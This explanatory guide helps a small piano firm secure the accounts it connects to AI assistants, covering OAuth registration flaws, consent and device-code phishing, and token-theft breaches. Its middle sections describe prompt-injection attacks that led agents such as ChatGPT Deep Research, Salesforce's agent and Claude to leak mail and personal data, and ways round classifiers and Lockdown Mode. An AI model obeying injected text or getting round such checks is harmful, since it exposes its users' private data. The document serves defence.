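Client registration gives an authorization server the client's name and return address. Developers can register their client in advance with each authorization server, and this works well when they know which servers they will need. But with MCP, users choose the connectors, often by entering an address, and no developer can register with every authorization server.

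Dynamic registration avoids this, since the program registers itself, but it has two main problems.

The first problem is that records pile up, because Claude Desktop on a Windows computer and on a Mac counts as two clients, even if the same person uses both. If all five people at Okafor Pianos used two computers each, a single connector could collect ten records for one program, and an administrator couldn't easily tell them apart. Anyone can add records without signing in, so somebody could also flood the server with them. Servers also have no safe way to signal to a client that its record has expired.

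The other problem is that a stranger can register any name and, on many servers, any return address. The MCP rules require authorization servers to accept only return addresses that exactly match a registered one, but this gives little protection if the stranger has registered their own.

In the newer method, the client's ID is the web address of a Client ID Metadata Document, which the authorization server fetches. The server checks that the ID in the document exactly matches that address and that the document lists the return address. It doesn't need to keep a permanent record of the client. If a program is published at `app.example.com`, an impostor would have to change a file on that website to use the program's ID with a different return address.

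Impostors can still publish a document on their own site and call their program "Claude". The change therefore helps users mainly if the consent page shows the document's host or the server accepts documents only from domains it trusts. Under Model Context Protocol, each server can decide whether to restrict domains this way. The documents also can't prevent impersonation through `localhost`.

Metadata documents will take a while to replace dynamic registration. Claude normally uses a metadata document only if the authorization server advertises support for both these documents and clients without a secret. Otherwise it falls back to dynamic registration and, according to Anthropic, creates a new client on every fresh connection. The Model Context Protocol project says a future version of the protocol will remove dynamic registration, but hasn't given a date.

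### The tests of 119 servers

Zhou and colleagues tested how well real MCP servers make these checks. They connected VS Code Copilot to 119 servers that used OAuth and recorded the traffic. Their software looked for nine types of flaw, partly by reading the traffic and partly by sending altered requests. The researchers checked the consent pages by looking at what appeared in the browser. They used their own accounts and stopped before any step that would have exposed another person's data.

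The software raised 379 alerts. The researchers checked each one by hand and confirmed 325 flaws, with at least one on every server.

| Missing check | Servers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict the return addresses that strangers can register | 114 | 95.8% |
| Insist on PKCE in its secure form | 81 | 68.1% |
| Show the return address on the consent page | 72 | 60.5% |
| Accept only the registered return address | 28 | 23.5% |
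| Reject client IDs that nobody registered | 12 | 10.1% |
| Use PKCE with the upstream service as well | 12 | 10.1% |
| Protect the return address while it passes through the upstream service | 7 | 5.9% |
| Cancel the one-time code after its first use | 6 | 5.0% |
| Match the reply to the request with an unpredictable value | 3 | 2.5% |

The nine counts add up to 335, so the total or one of the counts must be slightly off. Missing checks on return addresses at registration and on unregistered IDs together affected 115 servers, or 96.6%.

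The researchers reported the flaws to the companies and obtained nine CVE numbers, which publicly identify known vulnerabilities. Seven were for servers that let strangers register any return address. Another, CVE-2025-69898, affected a connector that could create, change and delete documents. Its server accepted return addresses that nobody had registered, so a user could have given an outsider access to the account by approving the request.

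The 96.6% figure comes only from tests of MCP servers with dynamic registration, because testing the others would have required registering by hand with each one. A server without dynamic registration can't let strangers register an address. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers in the survey, 1,118 advertised dynamic registration. The 115 servers with registration flaws are about 5% of the 2,428, and nobody knows how many of the rest had similar flaws.

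The sample may also make servers with dynamic registration look worse than they are. The researchers left out 316 of them because of strict company access controls, and companies with strict controls may well be more careful about registration too.

An open registration page doesn't let an attacker in by itself, because the attacker still has to get a user to open a link and approve the request. But users would have trouble noticing the attack, since 72 of the 119 servers didn't show the return address. Martin often won't be able to check where his approval goes, so it matters even more whether he started the connection himself.

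### Consent phishing

In consent phishing, an attacker persuades someone to approve a malicious app on a real consent page. The FBI warned in September 2026 that attackers were doing this to prominent people, according to *Attackers are going after prominent individuals through OAuth phishing, FBI warns* (Markovic, 2026). The attackers also approached the targets' families and acquaintances, according to a security blog article, *[GAME THEORY] The OAuth Prompt Is Becoming the New Diplomatic Pouch* (Wes, 2026).

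The attacker doesn't need the victim's password. Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof such as a code from a phone, doesn't stop the attack, because the victim completes it. The app can then use whatever permissions the victim approved, and changing the password doesn't remove them.

Nobody has checked who runs the app before a user lets it in. Wes argues that for important accounts, an organisation shouldn't leave the decision to let an app in to "one busy user". Ngozi could require her approval before any new app gets access to the firm's mailboxes, if the email provider has a setting for this. This would slow the tuners down a little, but they rarely need new apps.

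### Device-code phishing

Some devices, such as televisions and printers, have no convenient way to type a password, so they display a short code. The user enters it on a phone or computer and signs in there, and the device gets the token. The service doesn't check that the person entering the code is the one using the device, so anyone who can get Martin to enter a code from their own device and sign in can get into his account.

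Microsoft described a widespread campaign of this kind in April 2026. The emails, some of them written with AI to suit the recipient's job, led people to enter a code on Microsoft's real sign-in page, which gave the attackers tokens for the victims' accounts. The attackers got into many accounts but concentrated on people with financial or executive roles, whose mail they searched for invoices and details of payments. IMDA's *AI-Enabled Device Code Phishing Campaign* (2026), an advisory from a Singapore government agency, repeated the warning on the day Microsoft published it.

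Microsoft had observed an earlier campaign using this technique in February 2025, and TechRadar's *State actors are abusing OAuth device codes* reported in December 2025 that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. A code is valid for only 15 minutes, so many attempts used to fail because people opened the email too late. In 2026, attackers commonly used tools that created the code only after the victim clicked, so the time limit now gives much less protection.

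Criminals can also buy the tools ready-made. Proofpoint's *Device Code Phishing is an Evolution in Identity Takeover* describes about seven nearly identical versions that the security company saw within ten days in April 2026. Most campaigns targeted Microsoft accounts, and far fewer used Google as a theme. In May, the FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026) warned about a subscription service that let less technically skilled people carry out such attacks.

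Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) reported in September that the company and its partners had disrupted EvilTokens, one of the largest of these services. The attacks continued, and in November a single operation registered 468 devices to 326 Microsoft accounts at 305 organisations, according to the security company Huntress, cited in ThreatRoundup's *Device-Code Phishers Plant 468 Rogue Devices in 305 Entra Tenants* (2026). A device registered this way keeps its access after a password reset, so an administrator has to delete the device.

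These reports count attacks that security companies and the authorities noticed, so they don't show how likely a five-person firm is to receive such an email. They do leave little doubt that the technique works.

The campaigns targeted ordinary work accounts, not agents' connectors. However, *The risks of device code authentication for AI coding agents* (Oren and Edry, 2026) reports laboratory research showing that the technique can extend to AI coding agents. Its example is GitHub Copilot CLI, which runs in a text window. The risk applies to any program that lets people sign in with a device code, so users of such agents may have good reason to enter some codes and refuse others.

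Checking the web address doesn't help because, as Proofpoint points out, the page is real. Checking the app's name may not help much either. Microsoft asks people on the page to confirm that they are signing in to the app they expect, but the November operation used the sign-in for one of Microsoft's own apps, so the name probably looked trustworthy.

Martin can best judge a code by where it came from. He should enter it only if it appears on a device or in a program that he is using and has just told to sign in. He should not enter a code from an email, a document or a chat message, whoever appears to have sent it.

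Microsoft and Proofpoint both recommend that organisations block device-code sign-in wherever they can. Proofpoint suggests that administrators first run the block in a mode that only reports what it would have stopped. They can then make exceptions for particular people, systems or locations. Nobody at Okafor Pianos signs in to anything with a device code, so Ngozi can turn on the block without inconveniencing anyone if the firm's email provider offers it.

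### Four questions before answering

1. **Did I start this?** A genuine prompt usually follows something the user has just done, such as adding a connector or asking for a task that needs one. If the prompt arrived by email or message, don't use its link or code. Open the assistant and start the connection there.
2. **Who is asking?** Find the name of the connector in the assistant, then the host name on the consent page. The program's own name isn't enough. If the connector belongs to a separate company, that company should be the one asking for access to the upstream account.
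3. **Where does the answer go?** A password belongs on the service's own sign-in page, in a browser that the agent can't see. A key belongs in a settings form or on a web page for that purpose, and never in the chat. For an approval, look for the host of the return address. For a device code, identify the device or program that will get access.
4. **What if I'm unsure?** Decline or close the window, then try to connect again from the assistant's settings. If the connector really needs access, it will ask again. If the second prompt is no clearer, ask whoever manages the firm's accounts.

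Someone who has already approved a suspicious request should remove the app's access in the service's own settings, because changing the password won't revoke that access.

Here is how Martin could answer five prompts:

| What happens | What Martin should do |
| --- | --- |
| He asks for tomorrow's appointments, and a Connect card appears for the calendar connector | Continue, after checking the name and host on the sign-in page |
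| The assistant writes "Please paste your customer-records password to continue" | Refuse, and reconnect from the settings |
| A supplier emails him a code to enter on his email provider's real sign-in page so that he can view an invoice | Ignore the code and phone the supplier |
| He connects a new tool from Claude's website, and the consent page gives `localhost` as the return address | Stop, because the website should return to `claude.ai` |
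| A tuner forwards a link from his own assistant and asks Martin to approve the mailbox access | Refuse, because the approval could connect Martin's mailbox to the tuner's assistant |

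## Limit what a misled agent can do with the connected accounts

Martin can answer every credential prompt correctly and still lose data. His assistant already has permission to read and send his mail, so an email containing a prompt injection can lead it to misuse that access without anyone stealing a credential. The damage depends on what the assistant can read and do in that conversation.

### The three-part condition

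Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described three things that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- private data that the agent can read
- untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to send data out

Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", attributes the danger to the way language models receive text. The user's request, the emails and the tool results all arrive as one long sequence, and the model can't reliably tell which instructions came from the user.

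A misled agent can leak data by sending an email. It can also do so in ways people easily overlook, such as opening a web page, loading an image or showing the user a link to click, because a web address can carry stolen text to the server that receives the request.

If any of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails. For instance, if the assistant has no way to send data out, a hostile email can still distort the assistant's summary, but the attacker doesn't receive Martin's mail.

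Other kinds of damage require fewer conditions. An agent that reads a hostile message can cancel next week's appointments if it has permission to change the calendar. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* therefore broadens the third part to "downstream actions", which include changes to the firm's own systems as well as messages to outsiders. Although PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI vendors, its broader version is better for deciding whether to grant permissions to change or delete.

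### How two harmless connectors meet it together

PromptArmor gives the example of a company that connects an agent to Confluence, which holds its internal articles, and Zendesk, which handles customers' support tickets. The agent can read Confluence but not write to it, and outsiders normally can't write there either. In Zendesk, the agent can read tickets and reply to them. With both connectors on, a customer can file a ticket containing a prompt injection, which may cause the agent to look up an internal article and post it in the reply.

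The researcher Eito Miyamura demonstrated a similar combination in ChatGPT in September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails*. The hostile text arrived in a calendar invitation, and the private data came from the mail connector. Miyamura said the attacker needed only the victim's email address.

A review of each connector by itself would probably have passed all four. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the same weakness in formal terms. A policy might let a program either read sensitive data or publish outside the company, but not both. Software that checks each permission separately finds both on the allowed list and allows the forbidden combination.

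A connector can be part of the combination even if nobody remembers it. According to *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026), once a user connects an app to ChatGPT, the model can call it in any conversation where it seems relevant. If Martin connected a file store for one job in March, an email he asks about in December could still mislead the model into using it.

### The matrix for Okafor Pianos

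Ngozi can check all the connectors together by listing what each one contributes. The table below adapts PromptArmor's audit of common connectors to the firm. The last row covers web search because most assistants can do it without a connector.

| | Private data | What outsiders can write into | What can send data out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mail | Every message and attachment | Messages and attachments from anyone | Sending and forwarding |
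| Calendar | Customers' addresses, guests, notes | Invitations from anyone | Invitations to outside guests |
| Files | Contracts, payroll | Files and comments from people outside the firm | Sharing a file or a link to it |
| Customer records | Addresses, payment histories, spare-key notes | The online booking form | Nothing, unless the service also sends messages to customers |
| Web browsing | Nothing of the firm's | Every page the agent opens | Every search and page request |

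A conversation meets Willison's condition if the connectors and features switched on include at least one from each column. Mail alone meets it. Customer records combined with web browsing also meet it, although neither does alone.

Outsiders may be able to put hostile text into the customer records even though only staff sign in to them. In September 2025, Noma Security showed that this could happen in Salesforce through a public form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked Salesforce's agent about one of these enquiries, the agent leaked the contact details of other potential customers. Salesforce corrected its list of trusted websites and then restricted the links its agent could produce, according to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*.

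The assistant's memory can also contribute private data, because details from one conversation may be available in the next.

### What removing one permission changes

Suppose Martin's assistant can read everything in the matrix, send mail, invite guests and browse the web, but can't share files. An attacker sends an email written to obtain the notes about spare keys.

| Change | Private data within reach | Ways out | Can the email obtain a spare-key note? |
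| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | All four accounts | Mail, invitations, browsing | Yes |
| Disconnect customer records | Mail, calendar, files | Mail, invitations, browsing | Only if someone has copied the note into one of those |
| Block sending mail | All four accounts | Invitations, browsing | Yes |
| Block sending mail and inviting guests | All four accounts | Browsing | Yes |
| Block sending mail, inviting guests and browsing | All four accounts | None in the matrix | No, unless there is a way out that nobody has listed |

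Blocking mail alone leaves two other ways to send the notes out. As far as the matrix shows, the theft becomes impossible only when all three are blocked. Disconnecting the customer records protects the notes even if Ngozi has missed a way out, but the rest of the firm's data stays exposed.

Ngozi can do little about the middle column, because a firm that takes bookings has to accept messages from strangers. Willison generally recommends blocking the routes by which data can leave, because that reduces the assistant's usefulness least. That is probably right for mail and files. Disconnecting the records is safer for the spare-key notes, which the assistant seldom needs.

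### Documented cases

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour gathering material for a report. With Gmail and web browsing on, a single malicious email could make the agent send personal details from the mailbox to an outside server. The user, who had only asked for a report on the day's mail, would have seen nothing unusual. Radware tested only Gmail but said the same pattern applied to Deep Research's other connectors, including calendars, file stores and HubSpot, which holds customer records.

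Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September. A Radware spokesperson told The Record that the company hadn't seen anyone exploit it in the wild.

OpenAI also restricted the web addresses that ChatGPT could open, but Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around the restriction. This time the reachable data included Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive, GitHub and the user's earlier chats. A file the user shared once could also leave instructions in ChatGPT's memory, so the leak continued in new conversations. In another test, Radware sent no data out but altered a medical history stored in the memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

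Radware reported these problems on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. A company would have had trouble noticing such an attack, because everything happened on OpenAI's computers and neither the user's device nor the company's network would have recorded it (Radware, 2026).

According to Willison, in July 2026 Ayush Paul got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through its tool for reading web pages. Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem internally, stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetched.

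The hostile text can also come from a connector that the user chose. Wang and colleagues found that a ChatGPT app could add text to the conversation without the user seeing it, and that this text could later affect how the model used other apps. In one example, a user asks a legitimate hotel app for rooms in Tokyo and the model searches for rooms in Osaka instead. In another, the model calls the legitimate app when the user hasn't requested anything. The researchers demonstrated both attacks on six ChatGPT models.

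OpenAI reviews apps before publishing them, but a review may not catch the hidden text, since an app can fetch it from its own server later. The researchers told OpenAI about their findings, but when they wrote the paper, apps could still use the undocumented settings that hid the text. They argue that a full fix would require OpenAI to separate the apps from each other, which would also make it harder to combine them in one task.

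A user cannot anticipate some of the ways data can leak. In September 2026, Check Point reported that it had gotten a ChatGPT agent to pass data from one person's account to a different account through a channel inside OpenAI's systems, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. No entry in Ngozi's matrix would have covered that channel.

Researchers found all of these problems by testing, so the cases show what was possible but are little evidence of how often criminals exploit such problems. They also show that vendors usually block the specific route that let data out, after which someone may find another.

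*Security* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum by a user called AldiPower, describes a different problem, though it is a single unconfirmed report. The user had two connectors for the same MCP server, one custom and one from the app directory. ChatGPT reportedly began a task through one connector, then made a follow-up call through the other without telling the user. That call included a one-time confirmation code that belonged to the first connector. If this happens, a cautious setting on one connector might not apply to the whole task. Keeping only one connector for each service avoids this risk.

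### Five controls

| Control | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch connectors on for each task | Combinations that the task doesn't need | Mail, which meets the condition alone | Some jobs need two conversations |
| Read-only tools | Sending, changing and deleting through that connector | Leaks through search terms or through another connector | Someone has to send and save by hand |
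| "Always", "ask" or "never" for each tool | Every use of a tool set to "never" | Misuse of a tool set to "always" | Time to set up, and to review when a connector's tools change |
| Approval before sending or deleting | Actions that the user recognises as wrong | Actions that the user approves out of habit | An interruption each time |
| Checks outside the model | Many harmful calls, whether or not the user is paying attention | Harmful calls that look like part of the task | Some harmless calls fail |

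**Switching connectors on for each task** works only if the others are off. In ChatGPT, the model may call an app even if Martin doesn't mention it. He should also start a new conversation when he changes the connectors, because a hostile email that the agent has already read stays in the old conversation and could affect what the agent does with a connector he adds later.

According to PromptArmor, apps are on by default in ChatGPT Business, while Enterprise and Edu administrators have to enable each one. A small firm on the Business plan therefore has to turn off any apps it doesn't want.

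**Read-only tools** can still leak data, because whoever runs the service receives the search terms. The tuner's piano-age connector can't change any records, but a misled agent could enter a customer's address instead of the serial number. An attacker could get the address only by controlling the service or reading its logs, so the risk is small, though larger for a connector from a little-known company. PromptArmor also warns that some mail connectors download attachments to the user's computer, where a malicious file could do harm.

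ChatGPT's administrators can allow all of an app's actions, only read actions, or a custom selection. With a custom selection, they also decide what happens to actions the developer adds later. "Disable new actions" is the safest choice, and "only enable new read actions" is a reasonable compromise if nobody has time to check each new action.

Claude's **per-tool settings** are "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". They limit what the agent can do but don't change the token's scopes. Only "Blocked" doesn't depend on anyone's judgement at the time. It suits tools that the firm never uses, such as bulk deletion.

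**Approval** helps most if the prompt shows exactly what will happen. For an email, Martin needs to see the full address and text, because a message can look like an ordinary reply but have a customer's payment history at the bottom. Late in the day, he could easily approve a message to the right person with the wrong attachment.

### How often people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these approvals are correct, since most prompts concern safe, routine commands. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are apparently willing to say no when a request seems worth reading.

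Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured, and nothing dangerous ran if they approved.

| | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
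| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Anthropic's automated check | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either of them | 943 | 89.6% |

The last row follows from Anthropic's report that the testers stopped only six of the commands the automated check allowed. Adding a person to the check improved the result by about half a percentage point, and 110 commands would have got past both the check and the person.

People stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In Claude Code, 62% of users have either chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

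These results come from a company explaining why it replaced manual approval with its own product. They also concern shell commands, which are harder to judge than an email to a stranger, and the testers had no accounts of their own at risk. Even so, Yan's experiment with non-programmers had broadly similar results.

This is a good reason for Martin to require approval for only a few actions. If the assistant asks before every search, he could see 50 prompts by lunchtime and be close to the 5% end of the range when a dangerous one appears. If it asks only before sending, he may see five or six in a day.

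### How well checks and current models resist

In Anthropic's auto mode, a separate classifier reviews each tool call before it runs. The classifier looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Other software scans incoming material for hostile instructions and adds a warning to the model's context if it finds any. If the classifier blocks a call, Claude usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

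Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the check against prompt injection in July 2026. The company prepared 72 scenarios in which a successful attack would cause serious harm, such as data theft or fraud, and ran each one ten times.

| Model and setting | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0% |
| The latest Claude models with no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
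| GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

In this test, the Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without the automatic review. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the review stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% (3 ÷ 720) at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten runs of the same scenario are much alike, though, and counting each of the 72 scenarios only once raises the limit to about 4% (3 ÷ 72).

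Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than any of these models. This may have favoured or hindered particular models, and a determined attacker would adapt to the current one. OpenAI released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The test covered coding agents with a browser added, so the figures may not apply to an assistant connected to mail and customer records.

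Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks to find weaknesses in auto mode. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic made improvements. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary account of a stress test, describes how an earlier version did on a different task. When users' requests were ambiguous, it failed to stop 115 of 142 actions (81%) that went beyond what the users had authorised. A vague request probably gives the check too little to compare an action with. For example, "tidy up my calendar" could justify many more actions than "move Thursday's 10 am visit to Friday".

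Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval but wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. The check may miss an attack that looks like a normal step in the user's task, such as an instruction in a software project to install a malicious package before running the tests.

Checks can also block legitimate work. In the forum thread *ChatGPT App MCP tool calls blocked by OpenAI safety checks*, several developers report that ChatGPT intermittently blocked harmless calls before they reached the connector's server. One developer found that failed calls went through on a second try. This is annoying for someone working at a desk and could stop an unattended job altogether.

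Some checks use fixed rules rather than a judgement about what looks suspicious. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal and small-business ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits the web requests that could carry data out. Willison prefers this approach because clever wording can't change the rules. Lockdown Mode doesn't stop hostile text from affecting an answer, and OpenAI's security chief says it isn't meant for everyone because it makes ChatGPT less useful.

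Fixed rules can also have mistakes. Check Point found a way around Lockdown Mode in the desktop app, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

### Settings for the firm

Ngozi first has to find out whether her assistant asks before each action. Even if it used to, it may have stopped, because in late October 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In Claude Code, users' own permission rules still apply before auto mode's automated check, except for very broad "allow" rules. To see whether her connector settings also apply first, Ngozi can set "send mail" to "Needs approval" and ask the assistant to email her a test message.

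She then separates the work into two kinds of conversation, with web browsing off in both:

| Tool | Mail and calendar conversation | Customer-records conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search and read mail and calendar | Always | Off |
| Send mail | Ask for Martin, never for the others | Off |
| Invite outside guests | Ask | Off |
| Read price lists | Always | Always |
| Share files | Never | Never |
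| Search customer records | Off | Always |
| Delete anything | Never | Never |

In the customer-records conversation, the agent can read private data and may encounter hostile text from the booking form, but it has no listed way to send anything out. Ngozi also has to keep the assistant's memory off in that conversation, or a spare-key note could turn up later in one where the agent can send mail.

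The arrangement makes some jobs slower. To email a customer about an unpaid invoice, Martin looks up the balance in one conversation and types it into the other. He would probably find this tiresome thirty times a day, but the firm has only a few late payers each week.

Nobody is awake to approve the overnight reminders, so Ngozi doesn't give that agent a tool for sending mail. An ordinary program puts the customer's name and appointment time into a fixed message and sends it to the address on file. Hostile text in the booking form can't change the recipient or add a payment history, because the program doesn't use the model's output to write or address the message.

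Martin's mail conversation still meets all three parts of the condition, and his approval is one of the few safeguards protecting the firm's correspondence from a hostile email. Ngozi asks him to read the recipient's address aloud before he approves.

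## Judge the companies that hold the tokens

Ngozi's settings control what the assistant does, but they don't restrict someone who steals a token from the company that stores it and calls the email provider directly. Only the token's scopes and expiry date limit what that person can do.

A keyless connection usually leaves a token with the agent's maker, the connector's operator or an integration platform, which is a company that runs connectors for other companies' agents and stores their users' tokens and keys. Users may never have heard of the platform. Hyperagent, an agent service, let customers connect Google or GitHub accounts from its own website, but a company called Composio held many of the tokens, according to Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026).

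If outside companies ran all four of Ngozi's connectors and all five people signed in to each, the assistant's maker would hold 20 tokens and each operator another five. A thief who stole the mail connector operator's tokens could get into five mailboxes, while one who stole the maker's tokens could get into all four services, because each operator's server uses its own stored token whenever it receives a valid request.

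Someone who steals a token needs neither a password nor a second factor, because the service checks those only at sign-in. According to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), OAuth tokens are rarely reviewed after the first approval.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a sales-software company. Many businesses had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy large amounts of data from those businesses' Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), describes the theft. The tokens were valid, so the attackers didn't need a flaw in Salesforce.

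They counted the records of each type, including users and support cases, and exported the data. Then they searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Customers sometimes put these credentials in support requests, so a token for Salesforce could give access to systems that nobody had connected to Drift. The spare-key notes in Okafor Pianos' records would be just as useful to a thief who stole a copy.

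Google's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesloft initially indicated that customers who hadn't connected Salesforce were safe, but on 28 August Google confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email feature and used them to read a very small number of mailboxes. The attackers could open only the mailboxes that someone had connected to Drift.

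Mandiant, the Google-owned security company that Salesloft hired to investigate, found that the attackers had gained access to GitHub before they stole the tokens, according to Hackread's *Salesloft Drift Breach Traced to GitHub Compromise and Stolen OAuth Tokens*.

Much the same thing happened ten months later at Klue, which sells market intelligence. Attackers got into the part of Klue's systems that handled its connections and took customers' data from Salesforce and other sales platforms. Poireault (2026), in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*, counted at least five cybersecurity firms among the victims. Those firms presumably secure their own systems better than most, but that couldn't protect data they had allowed Klue to fetch.

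### Context.ai and Vercel, April 2026

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. Its April 2026 breach began at a much smaller company, Context.ai, whose AI Office Suite let agents work in a user's other applications. The account below draws on both companies' bulletins, Vercel (2026) and Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), and on Trend Micro's timeline.

1. In about February, malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer and copied login details and tokens. The employee had reportedly downloaded cheat scripts for the game Roblox.
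2. In March, the attacker got into Context.ai's cloud account and probably took OAuth tokens belonging to users of the AI Office Suite.
3. One token belonged to a Vercel employee, who had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All". Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer, but its Google Workspace settings apparently let the employee grant these permissions.
4. The attacker used the token to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and then got into the employee's Vercel account.
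5. From there the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems, where customers' environment variables were stored, and decrypted those that customers hadn't marked as sensitive.

Vercel hadn't disclosed how the attacker got from the Google account to its internal systems when Trend Micro last updated its article, on 21 April.

The variables at step 5 can include API keys, database passwords and signing keys. Vercel says the attacker obtained them for a limited subset of customers, and it later found a small number of additional accounts. Trend Micro reports that the attacker does not appear to have accessed variables marked as sensitive. Vercel also checked the software packages it publishes, which many other developers use, and found no tampering. Someone claiming to belong to the criminal group ShinyHunters offered a much larger collection of Vercel data for sale, but nobody has verified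 the offer, and known members of the group denied involvement.

Sources differ on whether Vercel had encrypted the exposed variables. Trend Micro says in one place that it hadn't, but also reports the chief executive's statement that Vercel encrypts all of them. Vercel's bulletin says the attacker decrypted them. Most likely, the variables were encrypted in storage and Vercel's systems decrypted them for anyone with the right internal access. The "sensitive" setting was off by default, so customers who had accepted the default were exposed even if they had no dealings with Context.ai.

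Context.ai had noticed the intrusion in March. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, told one customer and shut down the affected systems. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the attacker had probably taken users' tokens. Shutting down the systems couldn't cancel those tokens, because Google decides whether to accept them.

### Composio, May 2026

Composio is an integration platform, so it stores tokens as part of its business. Its bulletin on an attack on 21 May, Composio (2026), lists 5,001 leaked connections to GitHub, 12 to Gmail and 29 to other services. Of these 5,042 connections, 19 were Composio's own test accounts.

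Composio says the whole list makes up about 0.3% of its active connections. Allowing for rounding, this means it had roughly 1.4 to 2 million active connections at the time.

The attacker tried many AI-generated attacks until one worked against an internal AI tool that monitored Composio's systems and reported broken connectors. The attacker used this tool to reach the automated systems that repair connectors, and eventually ran code in the environment where connectors' tools run. As at Okafor Pianos, an agent with more access than its job required had put the data at risk, but this agent belonged to the provider, and customers had no settings to control it.

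The attacker probably also had access to a cache (a store of temporary copies) containing 5,241 API keys. Developers used these keys to call Composio, and losing one can be worse than losing a single connection because one developer may have connected accounts for many users. Until the attack, a developer who turned off a setting called "mask secrets" could apparently read users' access tokens through Composio's interface. Composio now hides the tokens regardless of the setting.

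Composio didn't know whether anyone had misused the 5,241 keys. It cancelled them and then deleted every key created before late on 22 May, which stopped its customers' products from working until the customers created new keys. The 5,042 connections are the ones Composio could identify, and the company says it doesn't know the impact beyond them.

Some of Composio's customers were affected more than others. Mintlify had used Composio for its Slack agent and workflows but had always handled GitHub and GitLab connections itself, so those were never exposed.

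Composio also warned about sign-in links sent by email. The attacker used Gmail tokens belonging to some Composio employees to get into secondary systems that accepted such links. Anyone who can read a mailbox can request a link and open it, so a token that only allows reading mail may give access to other accounts.

### Stolen Claude logins, August 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic emailed some Claude users to say that malware on their computers had copied their login sessions. The malware was an infostealer, a common type that usually arrives with an unofficial download or a malicious app. According to the email quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*, infostealers collect saved passwords, browser cookies and credentials for other programs on the computer. Anthropic said it had no reason to think the malware was related to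 Claude.

A thief who copies a session cookie into another browser looks like a user who has already signed in, so two-factor authentication doesn't help. Anthropic believes that somebody picked the Claude sessions out of a stock of stolen data, according to SecurityWeek. Criminals sell such data in bundles, and Okta found session tokens and API keys for AI services for sale.

The thieves used up victims' paid Claude usage, according to Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026). Anthropic signed the users out, removed their saved payment cards and refunded unauthorised charges.

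A thief could do more in an account with connectors than in one without them. Someone signed in as Martin wouldn't see his connector tokens, but could ask Claude to find every email that mentions a bank account, and Claude would use the tokens to do it. Setting a tool to "Needs approval" wouldn't help, because the thief would be the one approving. The tokens' scopes and any restriction that only an administrator can change would still apply. The reports don't describe anyone doing this, so it is an inference from how connectors work.

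A thief can also use a connected account to get into Claude. Anthropic says that people sign back in to Claude with either a Google login or a link sent to their email address. A thief with a token for reading Martin's mail could probably request a link and get into his Claude account, and from there into the calendar and files. The firm's mailbox tokens therefore need the most care.

Anyone whose session has leaked should remove the malware first. Otherwise the malware can copy the new cookie as soon as they sign in.

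### The four thefts compared

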